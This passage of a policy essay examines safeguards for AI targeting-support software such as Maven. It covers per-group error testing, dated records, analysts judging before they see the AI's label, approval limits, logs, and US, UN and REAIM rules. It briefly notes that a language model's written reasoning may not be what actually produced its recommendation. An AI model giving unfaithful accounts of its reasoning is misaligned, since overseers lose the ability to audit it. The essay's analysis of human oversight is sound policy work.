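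## Safeguards and rules

Different failures need different safeguards. An officer with a picture taken that morning can more easily stop a mistaken strike than one with an old database entry, so an army could start by showing the date of every record. But dates cannot correct a model that mislabels drilling rigs, or help a commander who has no time to read them. Any safeguard becomes a formality when staff can complete it without learning anything that might change the decision.

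| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Error tests by group and region | Data bias | Testers report one average, or the army changes the model and keeps the old results |
| Date and source beside each target | Outdated records | Someone renews the date without looking at the site |
| Human judgement recorded before the advice appears | Automation bias and anchoring | Analysts type whatever the software usually says |
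| A required second source | Bias, outdated records and automation bias | Both sources come from the same database |
| A limit on approvals per hour | Haste | A commander approves 40 targets as one package |
| Exercises without AI | Deskilling | Instructors announce the outage in advance and choose easy cases |
| Independent civilian-harm staff | Outdated records and haste | They see the targets too late, or have time for only a few |
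| Logs for later review | Unclear responsibility | The log shows the click but not the evidence, or nobody reads it |

Experience with surgical checklists suggests that a safeguard may become a formality. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world found that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after they introduced a checklist. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had adopted checklists after the province required them to report on their use, found no significant fall in deaths, although the hospitals reported using the checklists almost every time. The first study may have overstated the benefit, or many Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklists were meant to prompt.

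### Testing and dating the data

Error tests reveal bias only if they report results for each group and place separately. The army also has to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. Under a 2 percent limit on false positives, the system in the earlier example would pass on its overall rate of about 1.3 percent but fail on the minority's 4 percent. At the 2023 panel that Woodcock reported on, the international lawyer Klaudia Klonowska asked what level of accuracy is sufficient, and compared with what. She said the designers will have to decide if nobody else does.

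Congress's defence act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before that framework is ready, including in simulated "military ranges" that put the software under time pressure. The army has to repeat the tests when the model changes, as the model in Maven did when the Pentagon replaced Claude.

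The strike on the school in Minab is the strongest argument for showing dates on target information. If the screen had shown when the building's use was last confirmed, someone might have looked for a newer image, though this is a guess about one case. A recent date may mean only that someone edited the coordinates, so the software could show separately when a satellite last photographed the site and when a person last checked who uses it.

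Jurriaan van Diggelen, who works on military human-machine teaming, told the same panel that users need explanations but may not have time to consider long ones. A short warning may help more. Gregor Pavlin of Thales said developers were trying to make systems warn users when the output might be less reliable than usual.

### Judging before the label appears

Software can hide its label until the analyst has entered one, so that the analyst cannot copy it. If the analyst types "drilling rig?" and the software then shows "launcher", both labels are on record and someone has to find out which is right. A commander could likewise write down how many civilians are probably in a house before seeing the software's estimate, which should reduce anchoring.

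Everyone in the West Point study identified the aircraft before receiving any advice, so that Kahn and colleagues could measure changes of mind. No group saw the advice first, so the results do not show whether deciding first prevents errors. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard, which gave 199 people a nutrition task with help from an AI, provides more direct evidence. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer, than when it simply showed them the advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An army that chooses software based on its analysts' preferences may therefore choose a less safe version.

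Military analysts would also have a clue that participants in such experiments lack. If software shows them only the vehicles it has flagged, they can guess that each one is probably a launcher. The army could mix in vehicles that the software did not flag, including some that testers have already identified. It would then soon notice an analyst who types "launcher" every time.

### A second source and time to read it

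Neil Davison of the ICRC recommended at the panel that users cross-check a system's output against other sources rather than rely on it alone. The benefit depends on whether those sources are independent, since a report based on the same database would repeat the database's mistakes and seem to confirm them. A rule requiring two sources therefore has to define what counts as a separate source, such as a different sensor or a person who has seen the site.

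Software could do some of the checking. The essay in War on the Rocks proposes a "live red team", a second AI system that continuously looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each target the first recommends. This second system could keep up with Maven, which human reviewers may not be able to do. But it could repeat the first system's mistakes if it uses the same records, and officers might come to treat a lack of objections as approval. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

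A limit on approvals would protect the time officers have to verify each target. If each officer may approve at most six targets an hour, they can spend ten minutes on each, and an army that wants 1,000 approvals a day needs seven posts staffed around the clock. Klonowska pointed out that people interact with a system very differently depending on whether they have one hour or five. Dorsey warns that software can generate target lists so long that staff skip verification entirely.

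These are good reasons for a limit, but they don't come from trials of one. A limit can't ensure that an officer uses the ten minutes it provides. The limit would also need an exception for launchers about to fire, and a hurried headquarters could easily start classifying most of its targets as urgent. Reviewers could watch for this by counting how often officers used the exception for buildings.

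### Practice, staff and records

Exercises without AI are meant to counter deskilling, but the evidence for them is indirect. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may get worse at working unaided after using AI, but it did not test whether regular practice without AI would have prevented this. An army can at least use such exercises to check whether its staff can still do the work. They are more informative if the AI is cut off without warning on a busy day, when some targets are already half processed.

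Dorsey calls training "absolutely paramount" throughout a system's life, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want it to cover commanders and technical staff as well as operators. Lectures about the dangers are probably not enough, since warnings did not stop people from relying too much on their computer aid in Linda Skitka's flight-simulator experiment. Training seems more promising when the software makes mistakes and an instructor shows trainees which ones they missed.

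Civilian-harm specialists can check for things that a targeting staff has no reason to check, such as whether a barracks has become a school. A full team might have found the school in Minab, though nobody can be sure. To be independent, the specialists need to report to someone other than the commander whose campaign they may slow down, and to have the authority to delay a strike until they have checked the target. A military can formally comply with a legal duty to maintain an office of these specialists while leaving it understaffed, and the duty Congress imposed on the Pentagon did not prevent the reported staff cuts.

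Logs cannot prevent the first mistaken strike, but they may prevent later ones. They need to include the pictures, scores and warnings on the officer's screen as well as the officer's click. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep language models' "reasoning traces", the steps a model writes out before its answer. They want the traces to be faithful as well as readable, since a model can write a convincing argument that did not produce its recommendation.

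Armies usually review approval records after something has gone wrong. If reviewers also read a random one in 50 approvals every week, they could identify officers who never open the video, even if no mistake has been found.

### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision support

Few binding rules require any of these safeguards. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must undergo reviews of whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

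The directive regulates weapons, so it does not cover software that only recommends targets. It applies to a drone that finds a truck and fires on it without further approval, but not to Maven if its identification of the truck persuades an officer to order an ordinary missile strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that such systems preserve human judgement because they influence the use of force without carrying it out. They consider this presumption flawed because the software frames the decision before the officer sees it.

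They propose extending the directive to decision support, with four requirements:

- A specific person in the chain of command is accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force.
- Human operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle.
- The Pentagon keeps logs and reasoning traces that people can read and audit.
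- Lawyers review the systems as a "means or method of warfare".

They also propose that the Pentagon buy only systems that resist tampering and reliably follow their operators' intent, and that it require suppliers to declare which parts of a model nobody can interpret.

The proposal for careful review is the hardest to enforce because, without a minimum review time or amount of evidence, an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds could claim to have complied. Naming an accountable person could also misplace responsibility if the Pentagon names the officer at the screen instead of the commander who sets the pace and the number of reviewers.

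American doctrine has been moving towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays its report. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, and it envisions systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An officer who now approves an attack might then only be able to object to it. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

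The same document has new material on reducing civilian harm. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a *Bloomberg* report. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Outsiders cannot compare that assurance with the doctrine because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

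A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva's version of the Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in September, but there is no clear public sign of a revised directive. Debate about the revision has focused on what counts as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions. A better definition would still leave out Maven unless the Pentagon also widened the directive's scope.

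### Does the duty to review weapons cover software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Lawyers can argue either way about whether this duty covers decision support. A targeting system injures nobody by itself, and an army does not send every map or pair of binoculars for legal review. But "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and software that finds targets, ranks them and proposes how to attack them affects how an army fights much more than binoculars do. A sensible test might be whether the software's output can determine whom or what the army attacks. Maven and Lavender would need a review under that test, while a program that schedules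 lorry repairs would not.

A single review before the software enters service would miss important later changes. The software's lawfulness depends partly on how long officers have to check its output, and commanders may change that during a war. Developers may also retrain or replace the model. Reviewers would therefore have to examine the software together with its staffing and procedures, and repeat the review after any major change.

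Whether a system counts as a weapon already affects how much legal review it gets. In September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The memo does not cover Maven, but if the Pentagon applied the same distinction to targeting software, a faulty target list might get very little legal review even if the missile used to strike those targets was reviewed.

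### Declarations, summits and the United Nations

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision support. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. One clause, which Kahn and colleagues quote, urges states to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI. The training should help them understand a system's capabilities and limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

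The clause is useful because it covers the people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it. But the declaration is not binding, and the clause sets no standard for judging whether the training worked, so a state could claim to have complied after showing its officers one set of slides. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public, but it is unclear whether their training was the reason.

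Davison of the ICRC said that users need time to deliberate, the information the law requires them to weigh, and enough knowledge of a system's limits to challenge it. Otherwise the human may become a spectator or a "rubber stamp". He also asked whether the law of armed conflict already sets a speed limit, since a person has to apply it. He sees existing law as the place to start and considers it an open question whether decision support needs additional rules. The ICRC does, however, want a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

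Negotiations at the United Nations have followed the same division. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

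Whatever the experts produce is unlikely to apply to Maven. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). An army that has an officer approve each target, even in 20 seconds, could argue that it is not using an autonomous weapon. A treaty restricting autonomous weapons would therefore give armies a reason to add a quick human approval and change little else. The experts' work may still influence decision support indirectly. In their May 2025 draft, they told states to take measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias, and an army could use the same measures for decision-support systems.

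In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026).

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI more broadly by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The resolution only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. On the same day the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against. That text is not binding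 either, but it shows that states can write a rule about the software behind a decision as well as the weapon.

Some governments want the United Nations to go further. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, Pakistan pointed out in the October 2026 debate that armies already use AI to identify targets. The United States replied that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain".

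Military AI also has its own summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Dutch government started in 2023. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of more than 80 countries endorsed non-binding principles, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which relays Reuters. The principles call for human responsibility, clear chains of command and, where possible, openness about oversight. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Officials described a dilemma in which a country that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that do not. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

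### What Congress has proposed

Congress could require safeguards without waiting for other countries. The House of Representatives narrowly passed its fiscal year 2027 defence bill on 22 July 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from development to operation.

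This could give reviewers the start of an error record for Maven. Its usefulness would depend largely on what counts as an AI incident. If the programme recorded only software malfunctions, it might leave out a strike like the one on Minab.

The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act had not become law by mid-October. Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's bill in July, partly over the war with Iran. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a version that only a Senate committee had approved. The same month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the final text.

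Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could use the same methods to get error rates for each region, or staffing figures for the civilian-harm offices, from the Pentagon.

### Can an army afford the friction?

Many officers would object that safeguards lead to deaths. A launcher may fire while staff look for a second source, and an opponent who skips the checks may strike first. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and requires a signed explanation for any rejected request. That requirement may be reasonable when a drone is approaching a base, but in ordinary targeting it would make a doubtful strike easier to approve than to refuse.

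The objection is sometimes right, because the delay from an extra check can lead to more deaths than the check prevents. Suppose an army nominates 100 trucks as targets, of which 90 are launchers and ten are harmless trucks with three people in each. An extra check identifies eight of the harmless trucks and saves 24 people, but the delay lets five launchers escape. If each of these launchers goes on to kill two people, the delay leads to ten deaths and the check still saves lives overall. At six people per launcher, the delay leads to 30 deaths, and the army would have saved more people by skipping the check. The break-even point is just under five deaths per launcher.

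For buildings, the main drawback of a check is usually the staff time it takes, which is a good argument for requiring stricter checks on fixed targets than on launchers about to fire. Strict checks are also needed for people whom software has rated as suspected militants, because mistakes about them are common and hard to spot, although some of these people will move while staff investigate.

Undetected errors also lead to deaths and lost advantage. If the enemy began with 100 launchers and the army in the example strikes all 100 trucks, the army's staff may believe they have destroyed every launcher. But ten remain, and a commander who trusts the count may send a convoy past them. The army has also used ten missiles on drilling rigs and farm trucks.

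The essay in War on the Rocks accepts that Western armies have to match their opponents' capabilities, but argues that restraint has political benefits because it holds alliances together and keeps the public's consent for a war. It doesn't measure how much public support a government loses after a mistaken strike, and losing a battle may also reduce that support. The author thinks armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at the speed AI makes possible, and should therefore redesign it.

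Armies could collect much of the evidence they need to judge whether safeguards are worth the delay in their own operations. For each safeguard, a headquarters could record how many mistakes it caught, how many minutes it added and how many targets escaped in that time. A headquarters that records only the escaped targets will conclude that every safeguard is a burden, because it will have no record of the mistakes the safeguards caught.
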